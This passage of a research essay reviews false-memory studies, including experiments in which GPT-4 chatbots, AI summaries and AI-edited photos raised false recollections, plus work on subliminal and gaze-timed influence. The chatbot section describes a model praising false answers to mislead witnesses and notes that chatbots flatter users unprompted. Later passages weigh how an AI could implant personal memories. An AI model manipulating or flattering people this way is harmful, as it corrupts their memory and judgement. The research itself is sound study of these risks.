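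*Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025) describes the procedure Loftus and Pickrell used. They first asked a parent or older sibling of each of 24 participants for true stories from the participant's childhood, and checked that the participant had not been lost in a shopping mall at about the age of five. They then posted each participant a booklet with three true stories and a false one. In the false story, the child got lost in a mall or large shop for a long time, cried, and was found by an elderly woman who reunited them with their family. The story included real details, such as where the family used to shop. Participants wrote down what they remembered of each event, and interviewers questioned them twice over the following weeks.

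By the end, Loftus and Pickrell judged that 25 per cent of the participants remembered all or part of the false event, and that participants remembered 68 per cent of the true events. When the interviewers revealed that one story was false and asked which, 19 of the 24 participants identified it correctly.

The original study had only 24 participants, so its 25 per cent rate represented six people, and critics had good reason to doubt the figure for decades. In 2023, Gillian Murphy and colleagues repeated the study with 123 people, after publishing their methods and analysis plan. They classified 35 per cent as having a false memory. Most of these memories were partial, and only 8 per cent of participants had what the coders called a full memory.

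Other researchers have suggested different false events to participants. In two experiments by Ira Hyman and colleagues, nobody recalled the false event at the first interview, but 20 per cent did by the second interview of one experiment and 25 per cent by the third interview of the other. Kimberley Wade and colleagues pasted childhood photographs of 20 students into a picture of a hot air balloon, and after three interviews judged that 10 remembered a ride, four of them clearly. Stephen Porter and colleagues suggested serious events such as an animal attack, and reported complete false memories in 26 per cent of 77 students and partial ones in another 30 per cent.

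The suggested event usually has to be believable. *Psychologists implant false beliefs to understand how human memory fails* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in which highly plausible events were much more likely to produce false beliefs, but only if participants were told the event had happened once rather than repeatedly. A claim that something happened repeatedly may be easier to reject, because a person would expect to remember at least one occasion.

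### Belief counted as memory

Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter (2015) falsely told students that they had committed a crime between the ages of 11 and 14, such as a theft or an assault, that led to contact with the police. Over three interviews, about a week apart, the interviewer applied social pressure, claimed to have strong evidence, and asked the students to picture the event. Shaw and Porter reported that 70 per cent of the students developed rich false memories of the crime.

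Wade and colleagues later reanalysed the data with two established coding schemes, which separate remembering an event from accepting that it happened or speculating about how it might have happened. The false memory rate fell from 70 per cent to 30 per cent with one scheme and 26 per cent with the other. Untrained readers who judged whether the students remembered a crime also put the rate at about 30 per cent. Most of the original 70 per cent therefore seems to have resulted from a broader definition of false memory, but more than a quarter of the students still appeared to remember a crime they had not committed.

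Alan Scoboria and colleagues (2017) applied one coding scheme to the reports of 423 people from eight studies. They classified 30.4 per cent of the reports as false memories. Another 23 per cent of people had accepted the suggested event to some degree without remembering it. The false memory rate reached 46.1 per cent in studies that combined the most effective techniques.

Chris Brewin and Bernice Andrews think even these figures give the wrong impression. In their 2017 systematic review, *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, they found that 47 per cent of participants in such studies had some experience of recollecting the suggested event, but only about 15 per cent had experiences likely to count as full memories. They also point out that these studies don't systematically measure what participants believed about the event beforehand, so nobody can tell how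 much the suggestion added.

The mall replication supports their distinction. When Murphy and colleagues asked participants whether they remembered being lost, only 14 per cent said they did, compared with the 35 per cent that coders had counted. Another 52 per cent believed it had happened but did not remember it. More than a thousand people acting as jurors, who read what participants had said about the false event, were easier to convince. They rated the descriptions as genuine memories 39 per cent of the time.

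Andrews and Brewin then went through the transcripts of the 43 people whom the coders had counted. On average, these people recalled about one and a half of the story's six core details, such as crying or the elderly woman. Two of the ten with "full" memories did not explicitly recall being lost. About half of the 43 described some other experience, such as getting lost somewhere else, that may really have happened. Andrews and Brewin concluded that the true rate could be as low as 4 per cent.

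According to Drouin and colleagues, Wade, Loftus and others replied that false memories naturally borrow from real ones, and that genuine childhood memories are also full of errors. Murphy and Ciara Greene said some of the six details were badly chosen, such as the child's age, which none of the people with full memories had mentioned.

The 4 per cent figure is probably too low, since a person who mixes a real fright in a supermarket into a false story about a mall still has a false memory. But getting lost is so common in childhood that a relative may have forgotten it, so some of the 35 per cent may be remembering real events. The balloon study is less open to this objection because few families would forget a balloon ride, though it had only 20 participants. None of Hyman's participants recalled the false event at the first interview, which also suggests that most did not begin with a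 real memory. This evidence is not conclusive, because repeated interviews also helped them recall more true events.

Someone trying to influence behaviour may not need to induce a false memory, because a false belief can be enough. The distinction matters more in court, where it can decide whether someone is a witness at all. Elke Geraerts and colleagues (2008) falsely suggested to people that they had been ill after eating egg salad as children. A substantial minority came to believe it, and four months later they ate fewer egg salad sandwiches when offered a choice. People who accept a suggestion are not a random sample, so the belief may not explain the whole difference. The study also involved only a very minor sacrifice, giving up a sandwich.

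### Undoing a false memory

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had a clear memory of a man trying to kidnap him from his pram, and of his nurse fighting the man off. When he was about 15, the nurse confessed that she had invented the story. Piaget stopped believing it but could still picture the scene. Giuliana Mazzoni, Alan Scoboria and Lucy Harvey (2010) found that about a fifth of the students they surveyed had at least one memory of an event that they no longer believed had happened. A memory can therefore persist after a person stops believing it, just as the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to someone who knows they are the same length.

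Aileen Oeberst and colleagues (2021) tested whether the false memories from these experiments can be reversed. With help from parents, they suggested two false childhood events, alongside two true ones, to 52 people over three interviews. Participants developed false memories of 27 per cent of the false events with mild suggestion and 56 per cent with strong suggestion. To try to reverse these memories, a new interviewer explained that a memory can come from family stories or photographs instead of experience, and that repeated interviews can create false memories.

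The rates fell to about 15 and 25 per cent, roughly where they had been at the first interview. Memories of the true events were much less affected, which matters because a warning that made people doubt everything would be a poor remedy. A year later, only 5 per cent of the false events still counted as remembered. By then the experimenters had told everyone the truth, so this figure measures how well the correction lasted, not how long a false memory would survive without one.

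Debriefing after the mall replication also worked for the vast majority, although three of the 123 participants still believed they had been lost, and they may have been right. In both experiments, the experimenters knew which event was false. A victim of a real deception might have nobody to tell her which event was false, although the general explanations that Oeberst used would still be available.

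### Chatbots that question witnesses

An AI system can ask misleading questions as easily as a person can, and it can respond to each answer. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 200 people recruited online, 50 in each of four groups. Everyone watched a two-and-a-half-minute silent security video of an armed robbery and then played Pac-Man for a few minutes.

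One group moved on without being questioned. A second filled in a survey of 25 questions, five of which contained a false detail. One of these was about a security camera at the place "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. A third group answered the same questions from a scripted chatbot. The fourth group also answered them, but their chatbot ran on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, and commented on each answer. Both chatbots claimed to work for the police.

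The researchers instructed the GPT-4 chatbot to confirm answers that fitted the false details and question answers that contradicted them. When one participant agreed that there was a camera, the chatbot praised the answer and added that the camera had probably recorded the robbers' vehicle. When another participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that the answer did not match the records. That participant later reported seeing the tattoo.

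Everyone then rated whether they had seen each of the five false details, from "definitely no" to "definitely yes", and did so again a week later. The table shows the share of these details that each group said they had seen.

| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questioning (control) | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot with feedback | 36.4% | 36.8% |

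On the first day, the GPT-4 chatbot raised the rate by about 26 percentage points over the control group and by 15 points over the survey. The scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from the survey, so the chat window itself seems to have made little difference. The feedback probably caused most of the increase. A human interviewer who gave the same feedback, or a script with ready-made praise, might have raised it as much, but the experiment included neither.

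Chan and colleagues emphasise that the chatbot group's false memories had not faded a week later, but the differences between the groups had narrowed. The chatbot group's rate was now about 16 points above the control group's and less than 8 points above the survey group's. The control group's rate had almost doubled, although nobody had asked those people a misleading question. Chan and colleagues suggest that source confusion was the reason, and the first memory test may have contributed to it by asking about a car and a tattoo.

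The chatbot group's average confidence in false memories was also about twice the control group's, but that comparison is misleading. Any false memory scored at least 1, and the control group's average was 0.475, so the averages must include people who had no false memories. A group with more false memories would therefore score higher even if its members were no more confident in each one.

The test also could not separate memory from belief. If a police chatbot had told a participant that the records mentioned a tattoo, she may have answered "yes" because she trusted the records. McCloskey and Zaragoza raised the same problem about Loftus's experiments, and the chatbot's claim to authority makes it worse here.

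GPT-4 is now an old model, so the result is a poor guide to what current systems could do. Newer models converse much better and might be more convincing. But if the effect comes simply from approving wrong answers, a better model might not strengthen it much. Chatbots also tend to flatter their users without being told to, so one could accidentally reinforce a witness's mistakes.

Chatbots can also help witnesses remember. *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (Dando and Adam, 2025) reports that mock witnesses remembered more in a later interview with a person if a chatbot had asked them a few brief questions soon after the event. Recalling something early tends to strengthen the memory of it. A chatbot's effect on memory depends on what it asks and how it replies.

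### Edited pictures and false summaries

*Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) studied photographs that AI had altered. In the experiment, 200 people each looked at 24 pictures for two minutes, played Pac-Man for two minutes, and then saw a second set. Depending on the group, the second set contained the same pictures, the same pictures with half of them changed by AI, five-second AI videos made from the originals, or AI videos made from the changed versions. The edits included adding a military vehicle and altering a woman's expression. Participants then answered questions about the original pictures.

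AI changed 12 pictures for some groups. People who saw the same, unedited pictures twice gave wrong answers to 18.9 per cent of the questions about those 12. The error rate was 23.7 per cent for people who saw videos of the unedited pictures, 31.4 per cent for those who saw the edited pictures, and 38.7 per cent for those who saw videos of the edited pictures. Every group saw a label saying that AI had enhanced the images. The label did not prevent the errors, and without an unlabelled group for comparison, we cannot tell whether it reduced them.

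Every wrong answer counted as a false memory, including a wrong guess. Participants saw 24 images for about five seconds each, so many probably had only a weak memory of a particular background or face. The experiment shows that a recent altered picture can replace the details of a picture someone has barely looked at. But it took place in one sitting and used pictures unrelated to the participants' own lives, so it doesn't show whether an altered picture would change how a bride remembers her own wedding.

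More realistic fakes do not always have a larger effect. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* reviews 22 papers, including one in which Gillian Murphy and Emma Flynn (2021) gave people fake news stories as text, text with a photograph, or text with a deepfake, an AI-made video of a real person doing or saying something invented. Some people remembered the invented events, but the deepfakes did not consistently produce more false memories than text alone.

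Text can also mislead people about what they have read. In *Slip Through the Chat* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had 180 people read an article on Thai elections, drug development or shoplifting. Some then read an AI summary of the article, and others discussed it with a GPT-4o chatbot. In both cases, the AI mixed falsehoods with the facts for half of the people. Those who talked to the misleading chatbot remembered more false points and fewer true ones than the other groups. They were also less confident about the true points they remembered.

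The abstract states that the misleading summary also increased false memories. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the summary's effect was small enough to be due to chance. With only 36 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Participants also took the test immediately afterwards, on subjects that meant little to them.

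A larger experiment from 2026 suggests that reading a false summary can be enough to alter a memory. *ChatGPT peut modifier vos souvenirs* (Adrien, 2026) reports that researchers from Georgetown University and the University of Washington showed people an animated accident and then a summary with one false detail. Zakon.kz's *ИИ способен менять воспоминания человека* describes what appears to be the same experiment, in which 331 participants saw a red car hit a pedestrian at a crossing and a day later read a short summary from ChatGPT or Google's Gemini. After accurate summaries, 83.6 per cent answered correctly, compared with 44.8 per cent after false ones.

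That 39-point gap may include some benefit as well as harm, since an accurate summary may have given people answers they had forgotten. Loftus, Miller and Burns found a 34-point gap in 1978 when they compared a correct hint with a wrong one in much the same way. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the similarity suggests that the AI summary was only about as effective as an ordinary misleading question.

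AI creates more opportunities to induce false memories. People now ask chatbots to summarise meetings, articles and conversations, often because they don't intend to go back to the original. Pat Pataranutaporn, who led much of this research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says in MIT Media Lab's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it* that a deceiver can persuade people they once read something on a newspaper's website, without building a convincing fake of the site, because people rarely question their own memory. He is probably right that this is easier than faking a website, though the experiments so far have altered memories of material that people saw only once and had little reason to care about.

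### An autobiographical memory implanted by AI alone

The researchers in these AI experiments did not try to give anyone a detailed false memory of an event in their own life. Researchers have done this without AI, with the help of a parent or sibling who supplied true details and appeared to vouch for the false event. Interviewers met the participant several times over a few weeks. An AI could conduct the interviews, might find personal details in someone's messages and photographs, and could invent a relative's testimony. But the person could ring that relative and ask, and studies that rely on cooperative relatives don't measure how often this would ruin the attempt.

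Another gap is the short duration of the AI experiments that tried to mislead people. Each involved only one or a few short sessions, and the longest follow-up, by Chan and colleagues, was a week. The results may not apply to someone who talks to the same chatbot every day for a year. Deccan Herald's *AI chatbots can make people ‘hallucinate’, a study finds* reports an argument by Dr Osler of the University of Exeter that people who rely on AI to remember and to tell the story of their lives can come to share its errors. The argument is theoretical, and testing it would require following people for months.

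None of the AI experiments measured whether a false memory changed what people did. It might not. A juror may misremember evidence and still reach the same verdict, and *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment* treats the link between altered memory and judgement as something to be tested. The egg salad experiment is the closest precedent, since it involved a childhood event, a four-month delay and a real choice. But it relied more on a false belief than on a detailed memory, and the suggestion was designed by people rather than by an AI. The stakes were also low, since believers only gave up a sandwich.

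In a full test, an AI would try to induce a false memory without a relative's help. Experimenters would compare the people it targeted with a randomly chosen group who talked to it about something else, ask about belief and memory separately, and observe a decision months later. They would have to leave the false memory uncorrected until then, which an ethics committee would have good reason to refuse unless the event was trivial.

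## Whether errors of perception, reasoning and memory share a cause

Drawings can fool the eye, and by analogy, the right words might fool thought and memory in the same way. This analogy has a weak reading and a strong one.

On the weak reading, any process that reaches conclusions from limited evidence will make systematic errors, because it has to fill the gaps with assumptions. Where an assumption is wrong, the errors tend to lean the same way. For example, faint moving objects look slower than they are. This reading is almost certainly right, and it applies to a bank's credit-scoring formula as much as to a person. But we can't use it to predict how large the errors will be, how many people will share them, or whether they will go away once someone explains them.

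On the strong reading, errors of sight, reasoning and memory come from the same mechanism, so facts about visual illusions also hold for false beliefs and false memories. A false belief might then be as immediate, as common and as hard to get rid of as the apparent difference in length between the Müller-Lyer lines.

### Priors as a common explanation

Inference from priors is the best candidate for a shared mechanism. *A novel visual illusion paradigm provides evidence for a general factor* (Makowski, Te and colleagues, 2023) describes a growing literature that attributes illusions to the brain relying heavily on prior knowledge when sensory evidence is misleading. Memory errors fit this account quite well, as when Bartlett's readers remembered canoes as boats. Some errors of reasoning fit too, such as the conclusion that Mary speaks French, which relies on an assumption about why the speaker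 mentioned John.

In other errors of reasoning, people seem to give the prior too little weight, whereas someone watching a faint object relies on it heavily. *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* (Berthet, 2021) describes a problem about a study with 4 men and 996 women. Dominique, a participant picked at random, is 23, is finishing an engineering degree, and likes to go out on Friday nights with friends, loud music and beer. The task is to judge how likely it is that Dominique is a man. Even if men were ten times as likely as women to fit that description, the probability would be about 4 per cent, because the 4 men would count as 40 against 996 women. People tend to let the description outweigh the numbers, which psychologists call base rate neglect.

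A defender of the shared mechanism can reply that people don't use 4 in 1,000 as their prior, or that they assume the experimenter included the description because it matters. Either reply may be right, but if a theorist can choose both the prior and its weight after seeing the answer, the theory will fit almost any error. For vision, Weiss and colleagues suggested measuring the prior separately and checking whether one setting explains several errors in the same person. This would also work for reasoning and memory.

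Makowski and colleagues describe a version of the theory in which people with certain traits linked to psychosis give less weight to priors in general, and so are less susceptible to illusions. If people differ in this general way, someone who is very susceptible to one illusion should also be very susceptible to others.

### Whether one visual illusion predicts another

Psychologists test that prediction with correlations. A correlation of 1 means people's scores on two tests rise together perfectly, and a correlation of 0 means one score does not help predict the other. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation the two tests have in common, so tests with a correlation of 0.23 share about 5 per cent of their variation.

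Grzeczkowski, Clarke and colleagues (2017), in *About individual differences in vision*, tested 144 visitors, aged 6 to 81, at the opening of a convention centre in Lausanne. For each of six illusions, visitors used a mouse to adjust one shape until it seemed to match another. After removing extreme scores, the researchers analysed 113 people and compared every pair of illusions. Only one of the 15 correlations was statistically significant, a correlation of 0.23 between the Ebbinghaus circles and a version of the Ponzo illusion in which a disc looks larger when it seems to be further down a corridor. With 15 comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about one time in seven. The researchers also ranked everyone on each illusion and averaged each person's ranks. These averages looked like those of people ranked at random.

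Makowski and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. They had 250 people online make judgements such as which line was longer or which circle was bigger, as fast as they could without making mistakes, in 134 trials for each of ten illusions. The shapes really did differ, so every answer was right or wrong. They found a general factor, meaning a single underlying score that helps to predict susceptibility to all ten illusions, and calculated that it explained 48 per cent of the variation in their data. Squaring the factor's loading on an illusion, which measures how strongly the two are linked, gives the share of variation it explains for that illusion. This share is 69 per cent for the vertical–horizontal illusion, in which an upright line looks longer than an equal flat one, but only 4 per cent for the Delboeuf illusion, in which a surrounding ring changes a circle's apparent size.

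Makowski and colleagues' model implies a correlation of about 0.49 between susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer and Ebbinghaus illusions, whereas the Lausanne study found a correlation of 0.08, or at most 0.14 after allowing for measurement error. Older people were less susceptible to the Ebbinghaus illusion in Lausanne but more susceptible to it in Makowski and colleagues' online study. The two methods probably don't measure quite the same thing.

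Makowski and colleagues argue that their method is better because it uses many more trials and doesn't ask people to report how things look to them. But they did not include a matching task without illusions, and they acknowledge that their general factor could reflect perceptual or other cognitive skills. Someone who is bad at judging lengths under time pressure might do badly on many of the tasks without being especially prone to illusions.

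More recent evidence favours the Lausanne result. Jastrzębowska, Ozkirli and colleagues (2026), in *Is there a neural common factor for visual illusions?*, tested 30 people on 13 illusions and found mostly weak correlations between how strongly people experienced each one. The clear exceptions were two versions of the same illusion, and two illusions in which details vanish from the edge of a pattern. They also failed to confirm earlier reports that people with a larger primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process what we see, experience some illusions less strongly. Thirty people are too few to rule out modest correlations, but the result agrees with several earlier studies reviewed in the paper. Susceptibility to visual illusions seems to be mostly specific to each illusion, although a small general component is still possible.

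### How unreliable tests hide a correlation

A weak correlation can also mean that the tests are bad. If a test gives the same person very different scores on different occasions, it cannot predict anything well, including a score on another test. Psychologists measure reliability on a scale that usually runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfectly consistent test. The standard formula is:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first test × reliability of second test)

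If the true correlation is 0.5 and the two tests have reliabilities of 0.54 and 0.57, the observed correlation will be about 0.5 × 0.55, or 0.28. If the true correlation is 0.3, the observed one will be about 0.17, which a study of a hundred people could easily fail to detect.

Unreliable measurement doesn't explain the Lausanne result. When people made the same adjustment twice, the correlation between their two attempts ranged from 0.50 to 0.74, depending on the illusion. A conference abstract, *Individual differences in vision*, also reports that each illusion's strength was stable within a person over a year, although the strengths of different illusions were almost unrelated.

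### Whether one false memory predicts another

The reliabilities of 0.54 and 0.57 in the example come from research on false memories. Ost, Blank and colleagues (2013), in *False Memory ≠ False Memory*, showed 120 students security footage of a robbery and then gave them false details about it, either in a written statement or through an actor posing as another participant. The students also did a word-list task like Roediger and McDermott's. Both tasks produced false memories, but students who made more errors on one did not tend to make more on the other. Across 30 comparisons between the two tasks, the average correlation was −0.01. Tests with these reliabilities would shrink a real correlation by almost half, which is not enough to reduce a strong one to zero.

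Devitt and Foster (2025), in *Age-related changes in susceptibility to false memories in different tasks*, ran a larger online test with 166 younger and 188 older adults, about 300 of whom also did a word-list task. They added a task in which people see words such as "snowman" and "sandcastle" and may later claim to have seen "sandman". Among younger adults, errors on this task had a correlation of 0.39 with errors on the word lists. But some people are more likely than others to say they saw a word, even when it is completely new. When Devitt and Foster subtracted false claims about completely new words, the correlation fell to 0.06. Errors caused by misleading details had almost no correlation with word-list errors in either age group. This evidence is weaker because the test included only four misleading details and they could not calculate its reliability.

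Some studies do find a link between different kinds of false memory. *The Malleability of Developmental Trends in Neutral and Negative Memory Illusions* reports correlations of 0.23 to 0.38 between word-list errors and errors caused by suggestion, after allowing for age. The suggested details in that experiment were related in meaning to what people had seen, as in the word lists, so the two tasks were more alike than usual. Devitt and Foster also cite three studies of younger adults whose correlations averaged 0.13. A small link is therefore plausible, but it would be of little use for predicting which errors a particular person will make.

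### Whether some people are biased in general

Research on judgement supports the same conclusion. In *Individual differences in cognitive biases*, Teovanović, Knežević and Stankov (2015) tested 243 students for seven biases, including base rate neglect and the sunk cost effect, in which people persist with a bad project because they have already spent money on it. The analysis produced two factors, but the researchers doubted that these were robust. They concluded that most of what the tests reliably measured was unique to each bias, and that a single factor of rationality was implausible. According to Berthet, all but one of their tests had a reliability above 0.70, so noise is not a good explanation for the lack of a single factor here either.

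Other studies are harder to interpret. Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in Decision Biases*, gave 1,279 people surveys covering 13 biases. Berthet reports that the total scores had reliabilities of only 0.37 and 0.23 on the two versions. These figures measure how closely answers to the different questions correlate. Because the surveys had only one question per bias, nobody can tell whether the low figures mean that each question is a poor test of its bias or that the biases have little in common. Psychologists have also studied together only some of the 41 biases that *The heuristics-and-biases inventory* lists as having tests of individual differences.

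### What the correlations leave open

These studies are good evidence against a general trait of gullibility, but weaker evidence against a shared mechanism. A mechanism that worked identically in everyone would cause errors without making some people more prone to them than others, so it would produce no correlations. Vision, memory and reasoning might also all combine evidence with priors, but use different priors, learned separately.

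None of these studies tested the same people on visual illusions, false memories and reasoning problems, which would be the most direct test of a common trait. Correlations across the three would probably be low, because they are low within each. But even if all three types of error came from the same kind of inference, they could still have different properties, so it is better to compare those directly.

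| | Visual illusions | Illusions of reasoning | False memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| After explanation | The picture still looks wrong, but people can stop believing it | The wrong answer may still appeal, but people who know the specific error can reject it | Many fade, but some stay vivid after the person stops believing them |
| Speed | A glance | Usually seconds, while the person works on the problem | Minutes for a word or detail, usually days or weeks for a whole event |
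| People affected | Nearly everyone, for the strongest illusions | From about a fifth to nearly everyone, depending on the problem and its wording | Nearly everyone for at least one word or detail, a minority for a whole event |
| Correction | Measurement settles the matter, but thinking does not change how the picture looks | Listing the possibilities often works without outside help | Thinking about the memory's source helps, but certainty usually requires a record or witness |
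| Duration | As long as the picture is in view | The error can recur with each new problem, and the false conclusion lasts until someone checks it | Days to years |

Errors of reasoning and memory share two properties with visual illusions. They are systematic, so their direction is predictable. And a false conclusion or memory can keep seeming true after a person has stopped believing it, as with the ace in the card puzzle or the kidnapping that Piaget could still picture.

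Errors of reasoning and memory do not simply share the speed, reach and resistance to correction of visual illusions. Comparing them to visual illusions makes them seem more immediate, more widespread and easier to check than they usually are. A false memory can't be checked with anything like the ruler that exposes an illusion of length, and it can last long after the conversation that produced it. In Ost and colleagues' experiment, people were as likely to accept the false details a week later as on the first day.

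### One trick for everyone

Even among visual illusions, few affect everyone. All 113 people tested in Lausanne misjudged the Ebbinghaus circles in the same direction, by between 5 and 35 per cent of the circle's width. For each of the other five illusions, at least one person's average error went in the opposite direction, though some of these reversals may have come from careless adjustments. *Acute technostress, schizotypal traits, and visual illusion perception in the general population* reports results for 35 people. If their scores follow a bell curve, about 88 per cent of people experience the Ponzo illusion and 99 per cent the Müller-Lyer.

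Beliefs and choices are harder to shift so uniformly. *The persistence of cognitive biases in financial decisions across economic groups* covers 3,346 people. The most common of ten biases appeared in 70 per cent of them and the least common in 28 per cent. False memories of words come closer to affecting everyone. Of the 302 people who did Devitt and Foster's word-list task online, 298 fell for at least one of its eight traps. But the words they fell for varied from person to person, so a deceiver could not count on creating a particular false memory.

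A single trick that worked on everyone would therefore need to exploit a process that is nearly the same in all people and also controls what they believe or do. The Ebbinghaus illusion meets the first condition but not the second. The low correlations don't rule out such a process, because one that barely varies between people would contribute little to them. But success with visual illusions is no evidence that such a process exists.

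Given the correlations, a deceiver who tested how strongly a person experiences one illusion would learn almost nothing about whether she would accept a false memory. But people who resist one trick may still fall for another. If three unrelated tricks each worked on 30 per cent of people, about 66 per cent would fall for at least one, provided that spotting one did not put them on guard against the rest. This would help a deceiver only if any of the three tricks could achieve the same goal.

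## Influence that goes unnoticed, and compelled behaviour

Hidden messages, card tricks, hypnosis and flashing screens are often suggested as ways to control what people do. For each one, we can ask whether people notice it, whether they could resist it if they tried, and how many act differently because of it. The answers do not always go together. Some influences go unnoticed but change almost nobody's behaviour, while direct orders are obvious and have changed the behaviour of most people who received them.

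### Messages too brief to see

In 1957 James Vicary, a market researcher from New Jersey, claimed to have raised sales of popcorn and Coca-Cola by flashing messages that urged people to buy them. He later admitted fabricating the data, as *Who does Red Bull give wings to?* recounts. *Subliminal Priming*, a research review, still presents his figures (a rise of 18.1 per cent for Coca-Cola and 57.1 per cent for popcorn) as the results of a real experiment.

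The effects of unseen messages in laboratory studies are more modest. These studies use primes, which are cues that affect how someone responds to whatever comes next. In a typical experiment, the prime is a word that appears for a few hundredths of a second, followed immediately by a pattern that keeps the viewer from making the word out. If the hidden word is "cat", people may be slightly quicker to classify "dog" as an animal. *Replication Unreliability in Psychology* notes that researchers still disagree about whether viewers process the hidden word's meaning or have just learned to associate the word with a particular response.

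These effects are usually short-lived. In *Short- and Long-Term Effects of Conscious, Minimally Conscious and Unconscious Brand Logos*, hidden logos of familiar brands affected how people sorted words five seconds later, which counts as long-term in this field. According to the paper, the effects would have to last much longer in everyday life and be much stronger to compete with everything else in view.

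Hidden words can sometimes affect a real choice. In 2006 Johan Karremans and colleagues flashed the name of a brand of iced tea, in a way designed to go unnoticed, and found that people were more likely to choose that drink, but only if they were already thirsty. A later study found the effect only when the brand was not the one people usually drank. Across many such experiments, the correlation between the hidden message and people's choices averages about 0.06. If the choice is otherwise about even, roughly 53 per cent of people choose the advertised drink with the message and 47 per cent without it. The message only tips people towards one way of doing something they already wanted to do.

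Psychologists have made bolder claims about cues that people can see but don't connect with their behaviour. In a famous 1996 experiment, students who had worked with words related to old age walked away more slowly afterwards. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues (2012) repeated it, timing the walk with infrared sensors, and found no effect. In their second experiment, the slowing reappeared only when the people running the sessions expected it. Dai (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, cites this among several failed replications, part of a wider problem in psychology, that have made psychologists doubt such effects. *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming* raises similar doubts about experiments outside the laboratory.

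### Asking at the right moment

A computer can also influence a choice by deciding when to ask for an answer. In *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze*, Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues (2015) played participants statements such as "Murder is sometimes justifiable", then showed them two answers, in this case "sometimes justifiable" and "never justifiable". An eye tracker recorded where participants looked. For each question, the computer secretly picked one answer at random as its target. It waited until the participant had looked at the target for at least 750 milliseconds and at the other answer for at least 250, then immediately asked for a decision. If this hadn't happened within three seconds, it asked anyway.

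Because the target was picked at random, people would have chosen it half the time if the timing made no difference. They chose it 58.2 per cent of the time in one experiment with 20 people and 55.4 per cent in another with 21. They did not realise that their gaze controlled the timing.

These figures exclude the trials in which time ran out. In 2018 Ben Newell and Mike Le Pelley pointed out that this exclusion alone could create the effect. Someone who already prefers the other answer may barely glance at the target, so time runs out before the computer interrupts. Excluding those trials removes many cases in which people would have rejected the target. When Newell and Le Pelley ran a similar experiment and kept every trial, the effect on moral judgements disappeared.

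Falandays and Spivey (2020), in *Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements*, suspected that Newell and Le Pelley's participants had firmer opinions on the questions than participants in the original experiment. They repeated the experiment with 56 students, using moral questions on which other students from the same population had split fairly evenly. They compared these with factual and other questions not selected in this way. Falandays, Spevack and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-Making in the Human-Machine Interface*, also give the original experiment's result with every trial included.

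| Experiment | Chose the target, time-outs left out | Chose the target, all trials |
|---|---|---|
| Pärnamets and colleagues, second experiment | 58% | 54% |
| Falandays and Spivey, evenly split moral questions | 63% | 52% |
| Falandays and Spivey, other questions | 66% | 49% |

The right-hand column is the fair comparison, and its largest effect is four percentage points above chance. The 52 per cent result passed a simple statistical test but fell just short on a stricter one that allowed for differences between people and between questions. A study by another team, *The power of attention*, avoided the problem of time-outs by making the answers appear and disappear in a pattern copied from an earlier participant's gaze. Falandays and colleagues report that people chose the target 53 per cent of the time on moral questions, and that questions about helping others showed no effect. If timing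 sways moral decisions, it seems to change only a few in every hundred.

### How attention tips a choice

Evidence-accumulation models explain why gaze might matter. They describe a decision as a running total that moves up or down as a person considers two options. In the standard version, the person decides when the total reaches a fixed limit on either side. In a version that includes attention, the total drifts towards whichever option the person is looking at, because the other option counts for less while it is out of view. At each moment:

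movement towards the viewed option = d × (value of viewed option − θ × value of other option) + noise

Here d sets the speed, and θ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks the value of the option the person isn't looking at. Suppose both options have a value of 0.5 and θ is 0.5. Apart from noise, looking at the left option moves the total towards that option at a rate of d × (0.5 − 0.25), or 0.25d. Looking at the right option moves the total the other way at the same rate, so the option that gets more attention tends to be chosen.

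If the options are worth 0.8 and 0.2, looking at the better one moves the total towards it by 0.7d. Looking at the worse one changes the total by d × (0.2 − 0.4), or −0.2d, so it still moves towards the better option, but more slowly. In this model, attention can reverse the direction only if the weaker option is worth more than θ times the stronger one, so it can settle a close decision but has little effect on a clear preference.

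The computer in the experiment waits until the person has been looking at the target, when the running total probably favours it, and stops the process there. It doesn't direct anyone's gaze. Falandays and colleagues simulated this with the values used above. The simulated people chose the target 56 per cent of the time when the options were equal and 52 per cent when one was much better. Discarding the trials that timed out raised those figures to 80 and 89 per cent. This supports Newell and Le Pelley's objection, because discarding trials exaggerated the effect more when one option was much better, even though timing had less influence in that case.

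Other experiments have tried to direct attention. *Eye Movements in Risky Choice* describes an experiment in which making people turn their eyes towards one face more often than another shifted their preference towards it by about 10 per cent. Showing them the face for longer without making them move their eyes had no such effect. Falandays and colleagues also slowed a mouse cursor whenever it moved away from the computer's target, which had a small but statistically significant effect on people's final choices. A computer that decides which choices to reward can steer people further than one that only adjusts the timing or the cursor.

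### Forced cards

Magicians have long known how to "force" a card, making someone choose a particular one while feeling that the choice is free. Pailhès and Kuhn, in *Influencing choices with conversational primes* (2020), tested a forcing technique invented by the British illusionist Derren Brown. To make someone think of the three of diamonds, the performer traces a diamond shape in the air and makes three pointing movements while asking them to think of a card and picture it on a screen.

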